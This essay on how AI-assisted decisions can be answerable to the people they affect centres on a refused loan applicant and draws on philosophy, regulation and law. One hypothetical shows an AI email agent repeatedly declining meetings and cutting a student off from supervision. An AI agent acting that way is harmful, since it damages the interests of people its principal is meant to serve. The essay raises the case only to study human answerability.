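# Answerability of AI decisions to the people they affect

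## What it means to answer for a decision

To be answerable to someone is to owe that person a reply when they rightfully demand reasons. Doctors, judges, employers and lenders have long answered for what they decide about other people. Many of them now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make these decisions or help with them, and it has become less clear who owes a reply, who may demand one and what counts as one. Philosophers, lawyers, political scientists and computer scientists have written about this problem, but they use its main terms differently. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, observed that hardly any two writers on AI mean the same thing by "accountability".

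In a hypothetical case, a lender refuses a woman a loan because her credit score falls below a cutoff the lender set. The lender bought the score from a second firm, which runs a model built by a third company, the developer. The lender is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses an AI system to make or support decisions about people. The applicant is the affected person because the decision changes her interests, whether or not she chose or used the system. She has never dealt with the scoring firm and does not know that the developer exists.

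Real scores can involve even more parties. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), an American lender may combine a FICO score from Fair Isaac, a VantageScore from the credit reporting agencies, and a score it creates itself.

The applicant may want to know why the lender refused her, to correct a mistake in her file, or to have someone review the decision. If she asks the lender, the scoring firm and the developer, all three can answer truthfully without helping her. The lender can say that her score was low, the scoring firm that it didn't refuse anyone, and the developer that it never saw her file.

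### The three stages of an account

Most writers on AI start from the definition of accountability in Bovens's 2007 paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. Bovens defined the term narrowly in order to check whether the institutions of the European Union were accountable at all. Accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is the person or body to whom the actor owes an account, such as a court, a regulator or the affected person. The actor must tell the forum what it did and defend it. The forum may then question the actor and decide whether it behaved properly, and its verdict can have consequences for the actor. Giving an account usually runs through three stages: information, discussion and judgment.

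At the information stage, the lender has to tell the applicant which data it used, what score it received, what cutoff it applied, and why it thinks this was a fair way to treat her. A web page on "how we assess applications" is not enough, because Bovens requires an account directed at a specific forum rather than the general public. A letter that the lender was free not to send is not enough either. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) points out that an actor who may have to give an account must decide in advance what information to preserve. If the scoring firm keeps no copy of the data it used that day, the lender may have little to tell her.

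Discussion means that the person affected can question both the adequacy of the information and the legitimacy of the conduct. She might question the information by asking whether a missed payment is really hers, or the legitimacy by asking why a payment she missed six years ago should count against her. A call-centre worker who can only read the score back to her cannot discuss either question.

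At the judgment stage, someone may find that the refusal was wrong, and consequences may follow. Scholars have disagreed about whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences. Bovens holds that it does, because the possibility of a sanction, even if nobody ever imposes one, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. The definition uses the word "consequences" to include ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress. The consequences also need not come from the forum that asked the questions. This matters to the applicant, whose own judgment of the lender has no effect unless a court, an ombudsman or a regulator backs it.

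Judging a decision also requires a standard, and *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) uses credit scoring to show that there are several. A credit score can be judged on whether it rates risk accurately, whether it would stand up in litigation, or whether the distribution of risk it describes is morally acceptable. An accurate score can fail the moral test, so a lender that has proved its scores accurate has not answered every fair question about them.

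The software is a poor candidate for the actor who must answer for a decision. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI system as a "proxy actor" whose stated rationales an auditor can examine, but only as a method, because such a system has no legal personhood. Finding the responsible people is also hard, because outsiders can seldom tell who contributed what to a decision, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. One remedy is to hold the organisation to account as a whole and let it deal with its own staff. That works within the lender but doesn't determine which of three companies should answer, although the lender seems the natural one to approach first, since it chose the score, set the cutoff and refused the loan. There is a separate dispute about whether some harms leave no one who meets the usual conditions for responsibility.

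### What has to be in place first

Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, name three conditions that make an accountability relationship possible. The first is authority recognition, which means that the actor accepts that the forum may call it to account, and the parties accept the standards and procedures. The second is interrogation, which exposes the actor to outside scrutiny, since answering only to itself would not make it accountable. The third is limitation of power, which means that this scrutiny constrains how the actor may use its discretion.

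Authority recognition is the biggest problem for the applicant. Novelli and colleagues derive it from delegation. For example, citizens delegate tasks to a public servant, who therefore owes them an account. The applicant, however, delegated nothing to the lender. They allow that the party who delegates and the party who receives the account may differ, but set the difference aside for simplicity. That difference cannot be set aside in lending. The applicant's authority to ask for an account has to come either from a law that grants it or from the fact that the decision affects her, and a lender may well recognise only the law.

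The other two conditions, interrogation and limitation of power, are easier to test. A lender that reviewed its refusals privately and reported to nobody would fail the first. A lender that answered every question at length but was still free to refuse anyone for any reason would fail the second.

### The stages in current AI

In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) describes accountability as a chain of states: someone delegates a task to an AI system, a forum requests an explanation, and a response follows, then debate, judgment, sanction and finally an update to the system, meant to improve future conduct. Kun applies these stages to present systems, using loan decisions as one example. In Kun's reading, work on accountable AI concentrates on the request and the response and often leaves out debate. Kun also argues that there is no accountability without a sanction, and draws a comparison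 with Magna Carta, which in 1215 set up a body of twenty-five barons to watch the English king, let any four of them bring him a grievance, and backed the body with military force.

Kun's example of failure comes from Houston, where the school district rated teachers with a proprietary algorithm that linked them statistically to their pupils' test results. The district used the ratings to decide on dismissals and merit pay, though neither it nor the teachers could find out how the software reached them. The teachers won in court about a decade after the system came in. That was a sanction, but for years before it the teachers had faced consequences without being able to ask questions.

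The example of success is pymetrics, a company that screened job candidates for client firms. In 2020 an outside team audited its code with its cooperation. Among other things, the team checked whether pymetrics correctly applied the "four-fifths rule", under which a selection process does harm if one group's hiring rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The company passed. If the team had found a fault, the company would have had 30 days to repair it before the team published. But, as Kun notes, the team reached its judgment without debating it with the company, and the only sanction was publication. The forum was the audit team, and rejected candidates play no part in the account. A woman in the applicant's position would have gained a fairer system, but she would have had nobody to ask about her own case.

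Two chosen cases cannot show how common either pattern is, and Kun calls for quantitative studies of the discussion stage. But the cases make it doubtful that good auditing alone will produce answers for individuals. The market will not produce them either. Kun criticises the proposal that developers should release products freely and let dissatisfied customers discipline them, likening it to a king who tells his barons to leave England if he plunders too much. A refused borrower is in a weaker position than the barons because she is not a customer and has no business to take away.

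### Giving reasons

The philosopher Angela Smith gives the usual definition in *Deep Responsibility*, that to answer for something is to give one's justificatory reasons for it. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012), Smith shows what "justificatory" adds with the question "Why are you so short?" A person can explain their height by pointing to their parents, but it makes no sense to ask them to justify it.

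A lender that tells a rejected applicant "Your score was 580 and our cutoff is 620" is giving an explanation. It reports a cause, and she can only check the arithmetic. If the lender says "We lend only to people who are likely to repay, and a record like yours is good evidence that you may not," it offers a justification, and she can argue that the record is wrong, the evidence is weak, or the cutoff is too strict.

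Smith says that a responsible person is open to such demands "in principle", because there may be nobody in a position to make them. The applicant needs more than openness in principle. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) identifies who can demand a response. Following an argument of Kiener's, it says that particular people have the power to oblige the answerable party to respond, and that they have this power because the answerable party had a duty to protect their interests.

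Smith's definition fits an automated refusal imperfectly. She holds that people answer for what reflects their own judgments about reasons, and a statistical weight inside a model may reflect nobody's judgment about borrowers. The lender can still answer for its decisions to buy the score, set the cutoff at 620 and refuse without further review, because those do reflect judgments. *Answerability without reasons* holds instead that demands for an answer fundamentally concern practical standards, not reasons. That view may suit the applicant better if nobody at the lender ever thought about her in particular, since she could still ask whether the lender met the standards that govern lending. Both accounts concern individual people, however, and extending them to companies requires further argument.

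### Blame, liability, transparency and explainability

Smith holds that answerability comes before blame. Being answerable opens a person to criticism, but whether criticism is due depends on whether they broke a moral norm. Baum and colleagues describe two ways in which an answer can prevent blame. A person can justify a decision by showing that there was no fault, or excuse it by conceding the fault but showing that blame would be unfair. A lender would have an excuse, for example, if a credit bureau sent it another woman's records and it could not have known. The applicant has a claim to an answer whether the lender has a justification or an excuse.

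Baum and colleagues go further and hold that someone can owe an answer without being at fault. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that answering for a harm requires an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, which no one has if the harm was unforeseeable. Kiener replies that the opportunity may have come earlier, when there was time to take precautions. This reply looks strong for lenders, who can take their time choosing their scoring systems.

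An organisation can also answer for a failure while no individual takes the blame. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself after its software tried to fit a 64-bit number into 16 bits. Kroll recounts that investigators could trace the sequence of events in detail, yet no person or team was held directly responsible, because programmers, designers, testers and managers could each have exposed the fault and none did. Kroll adds that the European Space Agency as a whole was certainly responsible.

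Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. A lender might settle the applicant's claim with a payment and never give a reason, or it might fully explain its decision and owe her nothing. Baum and colleagues therefore leave compensation as a separate question, even where they are sure that someone must answer for the decision.

Bovens distinguishes transparency from accountability, though the two are often equated, because openness need not involve scrutiny by any specific forum. If the lender published its rules and the developer published its code, the applicant could read both, but nobody would have to reply to the applicant. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) takes a similar distinction from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, between justification worked out alone and addressed to nobody in particular, and justification addressed to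 the people affected, who can contest it.

Technical explainability is the easiest of these to mistake for answerability, which also requires a forum where affected people can object. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents a system that matches patients to clinical trials, and defines an "accountable" decision-maker as one that returns a decision, a trace of its logical derivation, the assumptions behind it and the conditions that would reverse it. An excluded patient could learn a great deal from this, but the definition doesn't require a forum. A hospital could hand over the whole trace without answering for the decision, for example by refusing to hear the objection that the trial's age limit is arbitrary.

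Baum and colleagues describe the opposite case. The head of a research group lets an AI agent handle her correspondence. The agent repeatedly declines meetings, which gradually cuts a student off from supervision. The system is opaque, in that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, so the head cannot reconstruct which factors led it to decline the meetings. The student is still entitled to an answer, and the head can give one by defending or excusing the instructions she set, or by acknowledging the harm and apologising.

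Both cases are hypothetical, and they show only that a lender can explain a decision without answering for it, or answer for it without explaining it. An answer without an explanation has limits, too. The lender could defend its policy, correct the file and have a person reassess the application, but it could not tell the applicant why she scored 580. Software can sometimes generate an explanation, but *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which also uses credit scoring as its example, argues that such methods are inadequate and that "justifiable AI" is needed.

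### Answering to someone else

A lender may explain the refusal fully, but to someone other than the applicant. Lechterman gives the example of the World Bank, which political scientists have found remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. The Bank's defenders and critics talk past each other because the defenders are thinking of what an agent owes to those who delegated power to it, while the critics are thinking of what anyone owes to people they may have harmed. Likewise, an employee who explains a refusal to a manager, or a bank that explains it to a regulator, can meet an obligation to them and still owe the applicant an explanation.

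This happened in consumer credit with the Apple Card. In November 2019 customers complained on Twitter that Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, had offered women lower credit limits than their husbands. One man reported that his limit was 20 times his wife's and that a customer service agent could not explain the difference. The New York State Department of Financial Services analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. It also asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the department, and the bank could name the factors behind every decision, such as income, indebtedness or missed payments. The bank had not given the complainants that explanation. Federal law required it to explain refusals but not the size of a limit. The bank also made new cardholders wait six months to appeal, a rule it dropped after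 press coverage.

The regulator's work helped those customers, because none of them could have run a statistical test for bias across 400,000 files. Lechterman also reports the view that an AI system has to be accountable to its designers and operators before it can realistically be accountable to anyone else. A lender that cannot get answers from its scoring firm will have none to give its customers. But the Apple Card decisions could be explained, and were apparently lawful, the whole time the people affected could not get an explanation.

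*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes people in that position as "accountability-seeking", meaning that they assert that they are a forum and demand explanations or remedies, while those in power may comply, negotiate, deflect or refuse. The refused applicant can make such a demand today, but that does not settle whether the lender owes her a reply. She may get nothing even when the lender has a complete and satisfactory explanation of her case on file for the bank examiner.

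## The argument from trust to accountability

One way to show that the lender owes the applicant a reply starts from trust. Organisations that use AI want people to accept its results, usually without checking them, and it seems fair that whoever wants this should answer for what follows. In premises, the argument runs:

1. To trust someone is to be vulnerable to how they use their discretion.
2. Trust is warranted only if someone can hold the trusted party to an obligation.
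3. Organisations that decide with AI ask the people affected to trust those decisions.
4. Therefore, someone must be accountable for those decisions.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises as stated. They show only that the applicant has no good reason to trust a lender that nobody can hold accountable, and the lender could agree with that and still refuse her. The argument also needs the premise that nobody should ask for trust without giving good reason for it. Most people would accept this about a surgeon or a babysitter, and it is harder to dispute than the numbered premises.

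### Trust and reliance

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) compares three philosophical accounts of trust, all of which include vulnerability. The applicant is vulnerable to the lender, which set its cutoff at 620 and could have set it at 570. But people are also vulnerable to burglars, whom they don't trust. Premise 1 therefore describes one part of trust and doesn't show that the applicant trusts anyone.

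The accounts differ on what else trust requires. On the rational account, to trust someone is to predict from the evidence that they will do something, whatever their motives. On the affective account, it is to expect goodwill from them, meaning that they will be moved to act by the thought that someone is counting on them. On the normative account, it is to expect them to do what they ought to do, and the person who trusts them can blame them if they fail.

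Premise 2 is false on the rational account, because a good record would be enough to warrant trust. Ryan answers that the rational account describes reliance, which means acting on the expectation that something will perform, without holding it to any obligation. The difference shows in how people react to failure. Someone whose lift is out of order is disappointed, but someone whose friend gives away a secret may feel betrayed. In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) illustrate the difference with a case from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. A man brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues can reasonably predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but he has no duty to, so they can't complain of betrayal if he doesn't.

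Ryan concludes that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. They can have confidence in a system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to it, but it feels no goodwill and cannot bear responsibility. He borrows an example from the philosopher Herman Tavani, in which an imaginary robot chauffeur will not run a red light when the owner's wife needs to reach a hospital. The owner feels let down but has no grounds to feel betrayed, because the robot's programming left it no alternative.

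Ryan was responding to the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines extended trustworthiness to the technology itself. He worries that this diverts responsibility from the companies that build and use AI. On his view, if the applicant's score is wrong, the score was unreliable, and any breach of trust was the developer's or the lender's.

Another of Ryan's examples is a problem for premise 2. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him, but he isn't trustworthy. Similarly, if a lender treats applicants fairly only because a regulator would otherwise fine it, accountability has made it reliable without giving anyone a reason to trust it, at least on the affective and normative accounts. An applicant may well not care about the lender's motives as long as it treats her fairly. But then she only needs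 to be able to rely on the lender, and the case for accountability no longer depends on trust.

### Accountability in place of trust

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, defines trust as a relationship between peers in which one party believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what it will do. She argues that people cannot trust software because it is not their peer. More importantly, she argues that they should not need to, because engineers can build AI so that people know how likely it is to do its task and can hold the humans behind it to account. Societies have done this with banks and governments for centuries by keeping records, even though the brains of the people who work there are far harder to inspect than a machine. In a set of definitions on her blog, Bryson adds that transparency may create a feeling of trust while making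 actual trust unnecessary.

Bryson agrees that someone must be accountable, but argues that accountability removes the need for trust. On her view, a lender should make trust unnecessary rather than ask for it. She would make organisations liable for the damage their software causes unless they can prove that they took due care. She also opposes legal personhood for AI, which she calls "the ultimate shell company", because companies could use it to escape their obligations.

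Bryson's main example is the driverless car. In 2018 she wrote that within a week of every death such a car had caused, the world knew what the car had detected and why it acted as it did. But a refused loan does not bring investigators as a death does. Even if the lender kept perfect records, the applicant could not interpret them and would have to trust someone with the right skills to examine them for her. Bryson assigns enforcement to prosecutors and regulators, so her proposal seems to move the applicant's trust from the lender to the people who check the lender.

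### Obligations that come from a function

Other philosophers think Ryan and Bryson give up on trustworthy AI too early. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. This definition does not require goodwill or good character, which removes the main obstacle to calling machines trustworthy. Simion and Kelp then need to explain how a machine could have obligations.

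According to Simion and Kelp, anything with a function has a way it is supposed to work. A heart should beat at a certain rate because hearts that did so kept people's ancestors alive, which helps to explain why hearts still exist. They call this an etiological function. Artefacts also have a design function, which comes from what the designer intended. The two functions can conflict. A cancer-detection system designed so badly that it misses simple tumours works exactly as designed, but it fails at finding tumours, the task that explains why such systems exist. The etiological function takes priority in such a conflict, so this system is less trustworthy than one that finds the tumours. Trustworthiness comes in degrees, and the context determines how much is enough.

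They apply this to credit scoring. A scoring system plausibly has an obligation to be explainable, because people refused a mortgage need to know why to improve their score. A diagnostic system may have no such obligation to patients, who would understand little of the explanation.

The applicant would welcome this result, but it probably does not follow from the theory. Under the theory, the obligation has to come from whatever explains why credit scores continue to exist, and the most likely explanation is that they help lenders avoid bad loans. Lenders would presumably keep buying accurate scores even if no borrower could understand them. If borrowers should get explanations, the reason seems to be what the lender owes them rather than what the scores are for.

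In 2024, Kelp and Simion answered several other objections to their theory. One is that it implies that AI can betray people, which sounds absurd. They reply that this may not be absurd, because a machine with functional norms can betray people if betrayal means failing to do what others were entitled to expect. They add that if trust requires the possibility of betrayal, and machines cannot betray anyone, then everyone who claims to trust their car is mistaken, which counts against the rival theory. They also worry that patients who don't trust AI may refuse to rely on it, even though it is already better than doctors at diagnosing some cancers.

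A second objection is that having a function doesn't create an obligation to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion answer that the obligation applies only when the thing is functioning normally in normal conditions, so a satellite navigation device that nobody installs hasn't violated any obligation. This narrows the obligation but doesn't explain why a function should create one.

The most important objection for the applicant concerns systems whose function works against the people they affect. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, doubts that the theory extends easily beyond cases like cancer diagnosis. One test case is YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching. It might do this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories, and under the theory, it would then seem perfectly trustworthy. Kelp and Simion accept this, but only in the sense that the recommender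 is trustworthy at keeping people watching, just as someone can be a trustworthy gang member by promptly carrying out killings the boss orders. In their view, moral norms govern whether people should use such a system but don't affect how trustworthy it is.

That answer is consistent, but it makes the theory much less useful for the argument from trust to accountability. The gang member is trustworthy to the boss, and a credit score could be trustworthy to the lender in the same way, but the applicant would gain nothing from learning this. Premise 2 also requires that someone can *hold* the trusted party to its obligation. The applicant cannot demand reasons from a scoring model or take it to court, so even if the model has obligations, a person or company has to answer when it fails to meet them.

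The philosopher Fei Song accepts this division of labour. According to *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), trustworthy AI requires reliable technology and trustworthy people and institutions around it. In *Beyond the algorithm* (2026), Song, Savulescu and Dunn develop the idea by dividing an AI system into the technology, its developers, the professionals who use it, and the surrounding social and legal institutions. They set a minimum threshold for each relevant quality instead of adding them into one total. This suits lending, because with a simple total, a very accurate credit score could make up for a lender that never corrects its mistakes. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat some groups unjustly even if every person in it has goodwill and every machine is reliable. An applicant from a neighbourhood that lenders have long avoided might face such injustice.

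### Trust in the bodies that can impose sanctions

*The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) argues that most work on trust in AI focuses on the wrong person, a user who assesses a particular system, decides whether to accept the risk and then acts on the decision. Members of the public rarely do any of this. They often don't know they are dealing with AI, lack the expertise to assess it, and have no real opportunity to decline. The public, the paper says, "are not users of AI; they are subject to AI". Like Kun, Knowles and Richards conclude that the market won't discipline companies.

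Knowles and Richards argue that the system of rules and enforcement around AI is what the public can trust. They draw on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who studied how people come to trust institutions too complex for them to inspect. A patient trusts a doctor without examining the doctor's training, relying instead on familiar signs such as a white coat, on professional norms with visible penalties for breaking them, and on bodies with the power to impose those penalties. AI has had few equivalents of these safeguards. Knowles and Richards propose that companies document their systems for expert auditors, that regulators agree on what counts as evidence of fairness, and that decisions about particular systems accumulate into something like case law. Auditors would need the authority to enforce their decisions, and the public would need to see harmful systems withdrawn.

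This is a better version of premise 3. The applicant doesn't have to trust a scoring model she has never heard of, only the authorities responsible for policing it. Premise 2 is then the reason those authorities need power over lenders. But her reason for trusting the authorities is general. A regulator could correctly approve the model while her file contained another woman's missed payment. Knowles and Richards want people to be able to challenge AI, and think lawsuits would help develop norms for AI. They point out that people are less likely to go to court over discrimination that is hard to detect. An applicant who never learns what was in her file will seldom know she has a case.

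They are nevertheless sceptical about explaining AI to the public. They argue that experts must be able to understand how a system reaches its decisions, but suggest that public explanations of how it works would erode trust by implying that ordinary people have to check the technology themselves. They based this prediction on sociological theory, and a later experiment on court rulings gives some reason to doubt it.

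### People who never chose to trust anyone

Moving trust to regulators does not solve a deeper problem with premise 3. Many affected people never chose to trust anyone. The applicant at least chose to approach the lender. A worker whose employer introduces a rating system halfway through her contract made no comparable choice, and neither did a pedestrian who crosses in front of a self-driving car. Ryan himself notes that people who delegate nothing to AI are also vulnerable to it.

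A defender of the argument could say that the applicant trusted the lender, and that her trust extends to any supplier the lender chose to use. That is reasonable in her case but doesn't apply to the worker or the pedestrian. The defender could also say that "asking for trust" describes the position an organisation puts people in, whatever attitude they have towards it. People who cannot check or avoid a decision have to hope that someone made it properly. But the argument then rests entirely on their vulnerability, and the word "trust" is unnecessary.

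It is also wrong to make the claim depend on whether the applicant trusts the lender. Suppose a second applicant has been unfairly refused by three lenders. She expects the same from the fourth and applies only because she needs the money. It refuses her on the same score and cutoff as the first applicant. Ryan's definition requires confidence for a breach of trust, so she cannot complain of one. It is hard to believe that a lender owes less to people who have learned from experience to distrust lenders.

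### Reasons for the person affected

Coeckelbergh's argument does not depend on trust. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) begins with two conditions for responsibility that go back to Aristotle: a person must control what they do and know what they are doing. A banker who refuses credit on an AI recommendation he cannot explain has a problem with the second condition, because in a sense he doesn't know what he is doing. Most discussions of explainable AI consider only the person who acts.

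Coeckelbergh adds the person affected by the action, whom he calls the "responsibility patient". Responsibility is *to* someone as well as *for* something. The banker who cannot explain his decision therefore fails both to understand it, as he should, and to answer the person he refused, who can rightfully ask why. Her claim rests on what the decision does to her, whether or not she trusted the bank, chose it or had ever heard of its software. If she cannot ask, someone else may ask for her. For example, after an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, the pedestrian's family could demand an answer.

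The duty to reply falls on people. Coeckelbergh assumes, without arguing for it, that AI lacks the freedom and awareness that responsibility requires, so explanations from software are useful only as material for a human answer. The task is more manageable in that people don't normally give each other complete causal histories when they explain themselves. They select what the other person wants and needs to know, and Coeckelbergh recommends asking affected people what that is. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that these people need to know the purpose of a system and the norms and values behind its use, whereas research on explainable AI has mostly described how the system processes its inputs. The applicant would want to hear what lowered her score and also why the lender thinks it fair to use a score at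 all. Coeckelbergh says that society should consider whether to allow so much automation where decisions come too fast for anyone to answer for them, as in high-frequency trading.

The argument's weak point is the word "affected". One of Coeckelbergh's examples is a trading algorithm that contributes to rising food prices, which could affect millions of people. If the lender had approved the applicant, it might have had less to lend to somebody else, and that person would be affected too. The lender can hardly owe a personal reply to everyone its decisions affect. Coeckelbergh requires the demand to be rightful, which suggests a limit, but does not specify where it lies. Kiener's condition that the answerable party had a duty to protect the person's interests suggests one place to draw it. A lender plausibly has such a duty to everyone whose application it assesses, but not to everyone its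 lending affects. Coeckelbergh's argument shows that the lender should give the applicant reasons, but more argument is needed to show that anyone should penalise the lender for a bad answer.

The trust argument still covers some cases better than the argument from being affected. Suppose a lender promises that a person will read every application, then approves a man's loan without anyone reading his. He got what he wanted, so it is unclear what he could demand as an affected person, but the lender has broken its word to him. Both arguments apply to a patient who entrusts her care to a doctor using diagnostic AI. The refused applicant can use the trust argument only against the lender, if at all, and the worker and the pedestrian may have to rely entirely on being affected. Neither argument helps much with the kind of statistical bias the regulator looked for in the Apple Card case, for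 which Knowles and Richards's auditors are the better remedy.

### What explanations did to trust in court rulings

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin tested whether explaining AI makes people trust a decision that goes against them. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of 10 November 2026, describes the experiment. The researchers asked 859 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third read no explanation. All three then answered questions on seven-point scales.

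| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust (confidence that the process was reliable) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust (emotional confidence in the process) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked); 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The largest change was 1.4 points, in cognitive trust, and the smallest was 0.8, in the intention to appeal among people who read how the AI worked. The release omits the standard deviations needed to convert these differences into standardised effect sizes. If the scales ran from 1 to 7, the headline slightly overstates the results, because with an explanation, cognitive trust ended just above the midpoint, affective trust stayed below it, and people were still more inclined to appeal than not.

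Trust may have started low because the judge was partly a machine. In an experiment about divorce cases, *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* found that people trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones and were much less willing to go to court when an algorithm would decide, a difference of about one standard deviation. The Dublin release reports no comparison with a human judge, so it doesn't show whether an explanation closes that gap.

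The researchers attribute the effect to procedural justice, meaning people's sense that the process was fair. Feeling respected was the strongest factor, accounting for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. An earlier and much smaller experiment, *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), found a correlation of 0.78 between how fair people thought a procedure was and how trustworthy they thought the decision-maker was. That correlation cannot show which perception caused the other.

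The Dublin result counts against Knowles and Richards's prediction that public explanations would erode trust, although imagining one ruling is a weak test of how people come to regard an institution over years. It fits Coeckelbergh better, since people seem to have taken an explanation as a sign that the court owed them something. But the study measured how much people trusted the process, and premise 2 is about when trust is warranted. Ryan, again following O'Neill, points out that these can differ, because deceivers attract trust and honest people sometimes fail to. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes cognitive trust as a rational evaluation of how competent, responsible and dependable someone or something seems. This is also not quite what Ryan means by trust, since confidence that a process is reliable comes close to what he calls reliance.

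There are reasons to be cautious about the rise in trust. As far as the release reports, the groups differed in what they read about the AI, not in how good the AI was or whether the ruling was right. A general account of how the AI worked lowered the intention to appeal almost as much as an account of how it reached its recommendation. But a general account gives a losing party very little help in judging whether the court got their case wrong, so much of the effect probably doesn't come from people checking the reasoning and finding it sound.

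Courts may not have good evidence that their AI is sound. Jones's *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (2026) reports a review which found that evaluations of AI in the justice system measure its efficiency, not whether it helps people with their legal problems. According to Scottish Legal News' *Study*, researchers at Maynooth University and UCD found that the quality of the legal arguments could sway every major AI model they tested. Good advocacy sways human judges too, but a litigant with a poor lawyer would want to know about this weakness, and a court could explain its AI politely without mentioning it.

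Fewer appeals are not always a gain either. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two reasons for letting people contest a ruling: it corrects errors, and it respects their dignity. An explanation that makes people feel respected but discourages them from appealing may leave more errors uncorrected. Suppose that 100 people lose their cases, 10 of them wrongly, and that half of each group would appeal if they were given no explanation. If an explanation persuades one in five of those would-be appellants to give up, whatever the merits of their case, appeals fall from 50 to 40 and unchallenged wrong rulings rise from five to six. An explanation that gave people good grounds for trust would make the 90 who rightly lost less likely to appeal and the 10 who wrongly lost more likely to. The Dublin experiment could detect this difference only if some of its imagined rulings were wrong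 and others right.

The same could happen in lending. If a lender sends an applicant a courteous page about how credit scoring works, she may feel respected, trust the lender more and decide not to complain. She would then never find out that the missed payment in her file belonged to someone else.

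## How human professionals answer for their judgments

A patient harmed by her doctor has more ways to demand an answer than the refused loan applicant. The law sets requirements for doctors before they see a patient, while they advise and treat her, and after something goes wrong. But doctors give much of their explanation to colleagues and regulators, and the patient may never hear it. Judges give reasons for their decisions, which a higher court can reject, but they don't pay damages for their mistakes.

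### Before the patient arrives

Patients consult doctors because doctors know things that they don't, which also makes it hard for patients to tell good advice from bad. *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* (Haupt, 2019) describes the rules that compensate for this difficulty, including licensing. Doctors have to finish medical school and pass examinations before they may advise anyone, and Haupt's *Artificial Professional Advice* treats the licence as an advance signal that their advice will be reliable.

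In the United States, the medical profession sets most of these standards itself. *Professional Self-Regulation in Medicine* (2022) likens the arrangement to a social contract in which doctors acquire expertise and commit themselves to their patients, and in return the state lets them define good practice and discipline those who fall short. At this stage, doctors answer to a licensing board. Licensing gives a patient some assurance that her doctor is competent, but not an explanation of why the doctor recommended an operation.

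Doctors also owe their patients a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit. It includes loyalty, which means acting in the patient's interests, and care, which means acting competently and diligently. This duty is probably the biggest difference between a doctor and a lender. A lender normally deals with borrowers at arm's length and may refuse a loan just to protect its own money. Kiener's condition for owing someone an answer is a duty to protect that person's interests. Doctors plainly meet this condition, but it takes some argument to show that lenders do.

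### Explaining risks and options

A doctor owes the patient an explanation before treatment. The leading British authority is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). When Nadine Montgomery, who has diabetes, gave birth in 1999, she faced a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during a vaginal delivery. This happened, and her son was deprived of oxygen and has cerebral palsy. The barristers' case note *Montgomery (Appellant) v Lanarkshire Health Board (Respondent)* (Serjeants' Inn, 2016) explains that the doctor had not warned Montgomery because the doctor thought the risk of serious injury was small and that Montgomery, if warned, would choose a caesarean against her own best interest.

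The court ruled unanimously for Montgomery. It held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of any material risks in the recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. Whether a risk is material therefore depends on more than its probability. For example, a 1% risk of damage to the vocal cords matters more to a singer than to most people.

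The patient also has to be able to follow the explanation. A doctor who overwhelms the patient with technical information, or just collects her signature on a consent form, has not met the duty. The doctor may withhold information if the patient doesn't want to know it, if it would seriously harm her health, or if she needs urgent treatment and cannot take part in the decision. None of these exceptions lets a doctor withhold a risk to keep the patient from making what the doctor considers the wrong choice.

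The court considered several objections. Some patients would rather trust their doctor than hear everything that could go wrong, but the court answered that they can say so. Consultations are short, but the court thought a legal duty was needed precisely to make hurried doctors stop and talk. Some feared more lawsuits, but the court predicted, without making a finding, that patients who had knowingly accepted a risk might be less inclined to sue. It conceded that the outcomes of lawsuits would be harder to predict, and accepted this as a consequence of respecting patients' dignity.

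Under informed consent, the patient gets reasons directly and early enough to act on them. This would do little for the loan applicant, because informed consent depends on the patient's power to say no, and the lender doesn't need the applicant's consent to refuse her.

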